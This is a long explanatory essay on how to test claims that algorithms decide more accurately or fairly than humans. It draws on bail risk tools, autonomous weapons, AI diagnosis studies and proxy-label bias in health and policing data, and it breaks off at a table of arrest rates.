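# Verifying claims that algorithms decide more accurately or fairly than humans

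## The claim that a machine decides better, and the argument it supports

Algorithms now take part in decisions about bail, medical treatment, welfare benefits, road traffic and military targets. Some only give a number to a person, who then decides, while others act on their own. People who want to give algorithms a larger role often base their argument on the claim that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the judge, doctor, driver, caseworker or soldier it would replace, or that it spreads its mistakes more fairly. This is a superiority claim, meaning a claim that a given system makes fewer errors, or less unfair ones, than given people on a given task, population and measure. Evidence can support or refute it.

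Where life or liberty is at stake, a superiority claim usually opens a longer argument:

1. The machine makes fewer fatal or unjust errors than the people who now decide.
2. Refusing to use it therefore costs lives, or causes injustice that somebody could have avoided.
3. The objection that machines should not make such decisions at all does not outweigh that cost.
4. So the machine should decide.

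The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call the civilian version of this argument the "Awful Human Argument". One example they give is the work of the law professor Cass Sunstein, who holds that algorithms reduce errors and prevent unequal treatment. Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killing, describes a military version in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He notes that if engineers could build robots that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them, much as some human rights groups have argued that armies should use "smart" bombs where they have them.

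The third step of the argument replies to the dignity objection, which holds that letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies wrongs that person, even if the machine errs less often than a human would. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends a duty not to authorize a machine to start using lethal force unless a human has judged each killing legitimate. He reasons that the law requires somebody to consider the life that is about to end, as well as to sort people correctly into combatants and civilians. Heyns likewise thinks that a human must make the decision and bear the burden of each death. He extends this to enemy fighters, so the objection does not depend on harm to civilians. Some treat the objection as an absolute bar, others as a consideration that enough saved lives could override, and others reject it. Heller (2023) challenges the whole class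 of critiques that find autonomous weapons unacceptable because they are not human, and Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, are among those who answered him in a journal symposium.

Both Asaro and Heyns grant the machine's superiority for the sake of argument. Heyns supposes that autonomous weapons could obey the law and would provably save lives on average, and asks whether using them would still be wrong. Asaro would require human review of any automated process, "even if measurably better than human performance". This is sound philosophy, since it separates the moral question from the empirical one. But people tend to keep making the supposition outside the thought experiment, and a ministry that buys a weapon cannot stipulate its error rate. The weapon's defenders had not measured it either. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued, in Asaro's summary, that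 robots might follow the laws of war better than people because they could sacrifice themselves where nobody would expect a soldier to. Asaro objected that such forecasts concerned technologies that did not yet exist and used a metric that did not yet exist either.

Even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors per decision, that would not by itself mean fewer deaths in total. Heyns points out that they might kill fewer people in each conflict but more people altogether if they make states more willing to fight. If wrongful deaths per operation fell by half but the number of operations tripled, total wrongful deaths would rise by half.

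People can also refuse to let a machine decide and still use its skill. Asaro says that if a system tells civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, the soldier can use it as an adviser. Whether a human with this advice would decide as accurately as the system is a separate empirical question, and the evidence from criminal justice is not very encouraging. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in the courts, describes a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen. People who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

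### Six blanks

Nobody can test the claim that "the machine makes fewer errors" without knowing the system, the people it is compared with, the task, the measure, the population and the conditions. The table gives these details for a tool that American courts use at bail hearings and for an armed sentry robot.

| Blank | Court tool | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| System | The Public Safety Assessment, with the formula that turns its scores into a recommendation | A sentry robot in its automatic mode |
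| People | Judges who decide without seeing the recommendation | Soldiers guarding the same line |
| Task | Choosing between release on a signature and cash bail | Telling attackers from everyone else, and firing or holding fire |
| Measure | Share of arrestees for whom the decision does not fit what they would do if released on a signature | Non-attackers shot, and attackers let through, per 1,000 encounters |
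| Population | Arrestees at a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin | Everyone who approaches the line, including people who are lost, wounded or surrendering |
| Conditions | An ordinary hearing, where the judge may notice things that the tool has no record of | Day and night, all weathers, an enemy who tries to fool the sensors |

The court column describes a real test. The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula converts the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 hearings from a trial in which the judge saw the recommendation in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial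 as, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised test of such scores in criminal justice.

With the blanks filled in this way, the claim that the tool decides better came out false. On missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool alone would have misclassified significantly more arrestees than the judges did. Because no hearing was decided by the tool alone, the researchers could only bound the difference, but the bounds were tight enough to show that the tool did worse. It typically erred by being too harsh. In the hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, judge and tool disagreed in 284 cases, about 30%. In 195 of those, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature; in the other 89, the reverse was true.

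Other comparisons give different results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from elsewhere. In simulation, following the model could have cut either crime (in that study, mostly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two studies concern different systems and different judges, and this one is a simulation.

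The weapon column describes a test but has no result to report. Heyns lists sentry robots of this sort, made by Samsung Techwin, in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. They detected targets with infrared sensors and had an automatic mode, but in 2013 humans still operated them. The result of any such test would depend mostly on the population and conditions. Heyns thinks that a weapon which only returns fire on a traditional battlefield may meet the legal standard, while one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes may not. An error rate measured on a closed border strip would be weak evidence of how the same machine would perform in a town.

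### Predicting an outcome and deciding what to do about it

Predicting what will happen is different from deciding what to do about it, because two people with the same estimate can choose differently. The Public Safety Assessment separates these steps. Its scores estimate risk, and a formula then combines them with the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour to produce a recommendation. Another county could use the same scores and recommend bail for different people.

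Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a statistical model produces a probability, say a 65% chance that an arrestee will reoffend, and somebody has to set the threshold at which a probability counts as high risk. A lower threshold catches more future offenders but also more people who would have stayed out of trouble. They treat the choice as a value judgment. Judges face it too, and a strict judge accepts more needless jailing in return for less crime. At sentencing, judges also weigh retribution and deterrence, so a prison term for a low-risk offender doesn't prove that the judge misjudged the risk. Bail decisions allow a cleaner comparison, at least where the law requires judges to consider only flight and rearrest, as in the cases Kleinberg and colleagues studied.

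Even at a bail hearing, a correct prediction does not determine the right decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released on a signature. But some of those people would offend under either decision, so cash bail would not stop them from offending. The researchers acknowledge that the right choice may depend on what the person would do under both decisions, and that finding this out requires stronger assumptions.

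The gap is wider in war. Recognising a combatant is at least close to a prediction task. Proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must be weighed against the military advantage of an attack, requires a value judgement, which lawyers spell out with notions such as good faith and the "reasonable military commander". Even if a machine recognised combatants better than any soldier, that would not show whether it should judge proportionality.

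### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

The choice of measure alone can determine which decider looks better. Suppose 1,000 people come before a bail court and 100 of them would commit a crime if released. The base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 10%. Two deciders flag the people they expect to offend, and the court jails everyone they flag.

| | Strict decider | Lenient decider |
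|---|---|---|
| Would offend, flagged (true positives) | 90 | 10 |
| Would offend, missed (false negatives) | 10 | 90 |
| Would not offend, flagged (false positives) | 90 | 10 |
| Would not offend, released (true negatives) | 810 | 890 |
| Accuracy: correct calls among all 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate: flagged among the 900 who would not offend | 10% | 1.1% |
| False negative rate: missed among the 100 who would offend | 10% | 90% |
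| Positive predictive value: would-be offenders among those flagged | 50% | 50% |

The two are equally accurate, and half of each one's flags are right. Yet the strict decider jails 90 people needlessly and releases 10 who go on to offend, while the lenient one jails 10 needlessly and releases 90 who go on to offend. A third decider who released everybody would also be right 900 times out of 1,000. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

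Percentages also need stated denominators, because an advocate on either side can choose the denominator that suits their argument. The strict decider's 90 needless jailings are 9% of all cases, 10% of the people who would not have offended, and 50% of the people jailed.

Ranking the two deciders requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1, give a false positive its own weight, and add up the weighted errors. If a needless jailing is half as bad as a missed offender, the strict decider's errors total 10 + 45 = 55 and the lenient decider's total 90 + 5 = 95. If a needless jailing is twice as bad, the totals are 190 and 110, and releasing everybody, which totals 100, is better than either. A legislature, a court or an army has to choose the ratio, because no data set contains the right one. A superiority claim that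 reports only average accuracy in effect gives the two errors equal weight.

Now suppose the 1,000 are people approaching a military checkpoint, 100 of them are attackers, and anyone flagged is shot. The strict decider shoots 90 people who are not attackers. If only 10 of the 1,000 are attackers and its two error rates stay the same, it shoots 9 attackers and 99 other people. Its accuracy is still 90%, but eleven of every twelve people it shoots are not attackers.

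### Real people as the yardstick

None of this is a reason to demand a machine without errors. The psychologist Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, rightly argues that critics should compare predictive AI with what people do now rather than with an ideal. A rule that rejected every system with a known fault would leave the existing decision-maker in place even where that decision-maker does more harm. Heyns reports that defenders of autonomous weapons make the same comparison, and adds that human conduct in war is "not always a very high standard". Soldiers kill out of panic and revenge, which a robot typically would not do. Because a robot has no survival instinct, it can also wait until somebody shoots at it before it returns fire. Refuting a claim that a machine decides better therefore requires counting the errors on both sides, not just listing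 the machine's blunders, however shocking they are.

Inzlicht starts with the right standard but quickly concludes that the machine is usually better, citing decades of research in which simple scoring rules beat intuition. Solove and Matsumi argue, however, that bad human decisions do not show that algorithms decide better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that direct comparisons in criminal justice have mixed results.

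The result also depends on which real people the machine is compared with. Advocates of autonomous weapons tend to choose a soldier under fire, who is frightened and short of time. Asaro observes that remote control already removes the soldier from danger, and with it many of the pressures that lead to mistakes, while a human still decides whether to fire. He also warns against turning the allowances we make for people under duress into the standard for lethal decisions. An autonomous weapon could make better decisions than a frightened soldier but worse ones than a remote operator who has time to look.

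## Measuring how well people decide

Inzlicht's claim that algorithms usually beat human judgment relies on research that began long before machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. Grove and Meehl later defined them in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over informally, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation combines the facts.

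The rule can be very simple. In Inzlicht's example, a graduate admissions committee scores each applicant out of ten on grades, writing, likability and so on, gives each score a weight (say, 25% for grades and 15% for likability) and admits the applicants with the highest totals. People still supply the scores, and the formula replaces only the last step of combining them into an overall judgment.

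Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction and found the mechanical method almost always as good or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of such studies, covering predictions about human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither was substantially more accurate. The pattern held across different tasks, kinds of expert and levels of experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview with the person.

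This is good evidence that experts are not especially good at combining facts, but weaker evidence for replacing a particular group of experts with a particular product. "As good or better" includes many ties, which may justify using a formula because it is cheaper or more consistent, but not because it saves lives. The definition also starts from a given set of data, so it leaves out the doctor's skill in deciding what to look for next. Finally, an average over many studies doesn't show whether a particular court's judges would do worse than the tool it is about to buy, and the judges in Dane County, for example, did better than their tool.

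### Which people, under which conditions

To check whether an algorithm decides more accurately or fairly than people, somebody has to measure a human baseline, which is the performance of the people it is compared with. This means choosing the people, the cases and how to score the answers, and these choices can determine whether the algorithm or the people score higher.

Suppose a system diagnoses 75% of a set of patients correctly. On the same patients, ten doctors average 70%, the best of them gets 82%, and a majority vote of the ten gets 78%. The system is better than the average doctor but worse than the best doctor and the majority vote. Which comparison matters depends on what the system would replace. It may replace one generalist in a village clinic, or several specialists who confer in a large hospital. The best doctor's score also shows that a person can get more out of the same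 information, so better training might achieve the improvement the hospital hopes to get from the system.

Test conditions affect human scores as much as the choice of participants does. Giving doctors and the system the same written file isolates reasoning, but a doctor at work can also examine the patient, and a judge can watch the defendant. This extra information may help or mislead them, so withholding it could bias the result either way. Taking away reference books and colleagues can only be expected to lower human scores. People who practise with feedback tend to improve, and people whose pay depends on accuracy have a reason to try harder. Written case summaries make part of the work easier because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Participants also avoid the interruptions and fatigue of a real shift.

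### COMPAS and the lay predictors

A dispute about COMPAS illustrates several of these choices. COMPAS is one of the most used risk assessment tools in the United States, and people have argued for years over whether it is racially biased. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how it works. After an arrest, officials ask the defendant 137 questions, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model then scores the risk of any new offence and another the risk of a violent one, each from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The company Equivant owns COMPAS. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the tool had assessed over a million people since 1998.

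Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

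Whether COMPAS or people were more accurate in this experiment depends on whether the participants are scored individually or as a group. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%. COMPAS was therefore about three percentage points more accurate than the average participant and two points less accurate than the group. The group's gain was small because people tend to misjudge the same defendants. If 21 people were each right 62% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 87% of the time.

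In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the experiment gave lay people an unfair advantage. Several of them had spent their careers developing and studying risk assessment, though they said they had no ties to COMPAS. They pointed out that the descriptions contained almost nothing but facts that predict reoffending, whereas a court official has to find those facts in a thick file. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. They earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right. Holsinger and colleagues suspected that the bonus led some participants to research the subject online, but had no evidence that it did. They also noted that COMPAS's small lead over the individual participants was statistically significant.

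Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the more important objections by experiment. They recruited 645 people, again on Mechanical Turk, collected 50 predictions from each, and randomly chose who received feedback. They used the original Broward County data and three other datasets in which reoffending was rarer. In two of these, some participants saw a fuller description with ten risk factors from another tool, the LSI-R, including employment and substance use.

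Repeating the study under its original conditions gave nearly the original result. But COMPAS did much better than people at predicting violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were rearrested.

| Outcome predicted | Human baseline | People correct | COMPAS correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Average person, with feedback (Dressel and Farid) | 62% | 65% |
| Any rearrest | The same people's answers, pooled | 67% | 65% |
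| Any rearrest | Average person, with feedback (Lin and colleagues) | 64% | 65% |
| Any rearrest | Average person, no feedback (Lin and colleagues) | 62% | 65% |
| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | Average person, with feedback (Lin and colleagues) | 83% | 89% |
| Violent rearrest | Average person, no feedback (Lin and colleagues) | 60% | 89% |

COMPAS's 89% in the last row is far above the humans' score, but anyone could match it by predicting that nobody will commit a violent crime. The participants scored lower because they expected far too many defendants to reoffend, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Those who received feedback corrected much of this error within 50 cases.

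Lin and colleagues also looked at rankings, to separate this error from a poor sense of who is riskier than whom. One measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended received at least as high a risk estimate as a randomly chosen person who did not. Overestimating everybody's risk by the same amount does not change the AUC. Participants without feedback did worse than the tools on this measure too.

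The researchers had participants and models use the fuller descriptions to rank a group of people on probation by risk. Of this group, 9% later went back to prison. The half that participants ranked riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own statistical model contained 80%. When given only a few simple facts, participants and models ranked defendants about equally well. The fuller descriptions improved the models' rankings but hardly helped the participants.

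In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) reanalyzed the original answers from Dressel and Farid's study. According to PoliSciData's summary, he found that statistical models produced better probability estimates than the lay participants did, a difference that simple accuracy can hide.

Dressel and Farid's result holds under the conditions they tested, but Lin and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a court, where files are long and feedback is rare. An American court can exclude expert testimony that does not help it, and *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people. The later experiments considerably weaken that argument.

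The participants were still lay people, not judges, and they read vignettes. Lin and colleagues kept only the 71% who passed two attention checks, and paid them by a rule that rewards honest probabilities. A participant who gave a defendant a probability *p* of rearrest earned 1 − (*Y* − *p*)² points, where *Y* is 1 if the defendant was rearrested and 0 if not. Someone who said 80% earned 0.96 points if the defendant was rearrested and 0.36 otherwise. Participants made about $25 an hour on average, which is generous for this kind of work. The researchers trained their own model for Broward County on 6,214 other defendants there, whereas participants without feedback had no such cases to learn from.

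Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which tools also beat judges and correctional officers, so the use of lay participants probably doesn't fully explain the tools' advantage. But their results also suggest a cheaper remedy than a new tool. A court could have judges write down their risk estimates and later tell them what happened to the people they released. Lin and colleagues expect this feedback to reduce overprediction, though perhaps not to improve the ranking of defendants. A court considering a tool should therefore compare it with judges who get feedback as well as with judges who don't.

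### Doctors without their usual tools

The largest gap between AI and doctors published in recent years comes from Microsoft. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case answers each request and makes up a plausible result if the published case lacks one. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, because the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

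Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. In the system's most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the final answer.

The human participants were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each.

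| Decider | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Best physician | 41% | not stated |
| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, the OpenAI model inside MAI-DxO, alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures are for all 304 cases, of which the physicians saw 56. The systems tended to do better on those 56, so including the rest does not inflate their results. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have remembered the answers.

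The physicians' results are a flawed baseline because Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source. They had a good reason, since the published cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. But as they acknowledge, real doctors look things up, consult colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists, and the study included no specialists. The ban also restricted the physicians more than the model, because a language model without a search engine can still draw on a great deal of medical literature that a family doctor hasn't memorized.

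The physicians also worked alone but were compared with a simulated panel. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. They also asked the physicians to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged quick guesses.

It is hard to say how much of the gap these conditions explain. Books and colleagues would have to quadruple the physicians' accuracy to close it, which seems unlikely. The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO solves difficult published cases much better than a generalist working alone from memory, but not the broader claim that it is four times as accurate as doctors. Its advantage over a lone generalist could matter in a remote clinic, where a doctor may have no one to consult. Because every patient in the test had a serious or unusual illness, the study could not measure how often the system would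 find disease in healthy people. A fairer test would use unpublished cases, so that the doctors could use books and search engines and call a specialist without finding the published answers.

### Emergency patients in 2026

A study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026 came closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave the written records of real emergency patients to a preview version of OpenAI's o1, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. OpenAI had released the model in 2024, so it was already old when the results came out. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model was compared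 with two experienced physicians and had only the information available at the time.

Twelve points is a much smaller lead than Microsoft's sixty. The two studies used different systems and tasks, so the baseline alone cannot explain the difference, but one would expect a smaller lead when experienced physicians face the kind of patient they see every day. The lead may shrink further as the patient's stay goes on. The Slop, an anonymous news site and not a strong source, reports that the study covered 76 visits and that once more data had come in, the model scored 82% and the two physicians 70% and 79%, a gap that was not statistically significant.

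Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the same study also used 143 of the *New England Journal* teaching cases. It recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. A diagnostic score also leaves out part of what a doctor decides. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Brodeur, one of the researchers, warns that a model might name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

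### When experts disagree

The best physician in Microsoft's study scored twice the average, and such differences are normal. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova note in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that one generally cannot assume experts are consistent overall when they predict human behaviour. Suppose five judges are right in 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of their cases, and a tool is right in 72%. The tool is more accurate than the average judge, who is right in 70%, but if it replaced all five, the defendants who would have come before the two best judges would get less accurate decisions.

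The five judges are also only a sample. A confidence interval is the range of values for the wider group that are reasonably compatible with the sample. For the average of all judges like these five, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%. The tool's 72% is well inside that range, so the study has not shown that the tool beats judges in general. To narrow the interval, the researchers would need more judges. Giving each of the five another thousand cases would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which judges took part. With only two doctors, who scored 50% and 55%, the same formula would give an interval from about 21% to 84%, which is too wide to be useful.

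Small numbers of cases also add uncertainty. If the emergency study did cover 76 visits, the 95% interval around the model's 67% runs from about 56% to 78%, and the interval around the physician's 55% from about 44% to 66%. Because both diagnosed the same patients, the overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance. The proper test looks only at the patients whom one of them got right and the other got wrong. A twelve-point lead on 76 visits is nine patients. The model alone might have been right about ten patients and the physician alone about one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would come up about once in 85 studies. A split of fifteen to six would give the same lead but come up about once in 13. Researchers should therefore publish the split as well as the two percentages.

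Experts can disagree about whether an answer is right, too. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 112 diagnoses that the automatic grader had marked, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'. There were only five disagreements, and in four of them the physicians thought the automatic grader was too strict. Errors of that size hardly matter when the gap is sixty points, but they could change the result when it is three.

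### Reporting the baseline

Readers can judge a human baseline only if researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what a developer should disclose, including how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer who summarises the human scores differently from the model's, and does not use the mean, should briefly explain why. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

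Published work often falls short of these modest demands. Dressel and Farid assumed that their participants had little expertise in criminal justice, and Holsinger and colleagues reasonably questioned why they had not asked the participants. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

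Disclosing a restriction also does not make a comparison fair. Nori and colleagues stated in the body of their paper that the physicians were not allowed to use a search engine. In the abstract, they noted that the physicians were generalists, but compared the system's 80% with the physicians' 20% without mentioning the ban.

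## Accuracy measured against a stand-in for the truth

Researchers score both the algorithm and the humans against a label, the recorded outcome that counts as the right answer. If the label is wrong, even a well-chosen human baseline is of little use. Often nobody records what people care about, which researchers call the target. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but it has arrest records. A hospital wants to know who needs care, but it has billing records. No database lists who was really guilty or, in war, who was really a combatant. Developers therefore train and test their algorithms on a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the target.

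*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that human experts reason about outcomes such as disease or job performance, while a model predicts whatever label is available as a proxy. A test that scores both on the proxy measures the model on the task it was built for, but usually measures people on a slightly different task from the one they were doing.

Measuring rearrest instead of reoffending can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, half from a heavily policed neighbourhood and half from a lightly policed one. In each half, 200 would commit another crime if released. The police catch 80% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second, and never arrest an innocent person, so they would rearrest 160 people in the first and 40 in the second. A tool trained on rearrest and a group of judges each flag 200 defendants.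 The tool flags only people from the heavily policed neighbourhood, where arrests are common. The judges flag the 100 who look most dangerous in each neighbourhood.

| | Tool | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who would be rearrested | 120 | 85 |
| Flagged people who would commit a crime | 150 | 170 |
| Accuracy on rearrest, among all 1,000 | 84% | 77% |
| Accuracy on crime, among all 1,000 | 70% | 74% |

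The tool beats the judges by seven points on rearrest but trails them by four on crime. It may be just as good as the judges at telling who is dangerous within a neighbourhood, but it flags people too far down the risk list in one neighbourhood and ignores the other. A bigger test, with 100,000 defendants, would not expose this mistake. It would only narrow the confidence interval around the tool's misleading lead.

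Giving a model trained on a proxy more information can make it worse at predicting the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved a condition under which this happens in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Suppose that, among people who match on all the facts the model already uses, an extra fact is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the target, or the other way round. Then, if the extra fact enters the model linearly, the model will generally predict the target better without it.

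Their example is again the neighbourhood. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police catch more offenders, and so has probably committed fewer crimes. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is the lower risk, yet a model trained on arrests that uses the neighbourhood will give them the higher score. In the researchers' simulation, adding the neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but made predictions of behaviour worse whenever the neighbourhood's own effect on behaviour was small. They also proved that extra information generally helps when the proxy differs from the target only by random noise, so the danger comes from errors that follow a pattern.

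### Cost in place of illness

Researchers rarely get to examine a commercial algorithm. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health records. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year.

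The sample came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. It did not use race as an input.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory measures also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap arose because the algorithm was trained to predict the next year's medical costs, not illness. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the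 same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, because they had less access to care or made less use of it. The scores therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The paper's abstract reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

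They also compared the models with the hospital's actual enrolment decisions, which covered 1.3% of the sample. The table shows what would have happened if a model had filled the same number of places.

| Who gets the places | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients among those enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 2.9% | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 10.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
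| Worst predicted health | 6.7% | 7.6% | 29.2% |

The cost model was more than three times as good as actual enrolment at finding the right patients when judged by cost, and about 1.4 times as good when judged by illness. Using cost as a proxy exaggerated the model's advantage, but the model still did better when judged by illness, so a bad label does not prove that people would have done better. Actual enrolment is also an imperfect measure of human judgement, because the doctors had seen the algorithm's scores and enrolment depended partly on eligibility rules that the simulation could not include.

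The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined cost and health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A count of recorded conditions is still a proxy, because patients who don't see a doctor don't get diagnosed. The laboratory results are somewhat reassuring because they measure severity more directly, but they also require some contact with a doctor.

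### Rearrest in place of crime

Courts have no direct test of whether someone has reoffended, so risk tools predict rearrest. People who defend this practice usually concede that arrests for drug and traffic offences depend heavily on where the police look. They put more trust in arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether arrests are a reliable stand-in for offenses. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or White. The researchers calculated how often these incidents led to an arrest.

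| Crime | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

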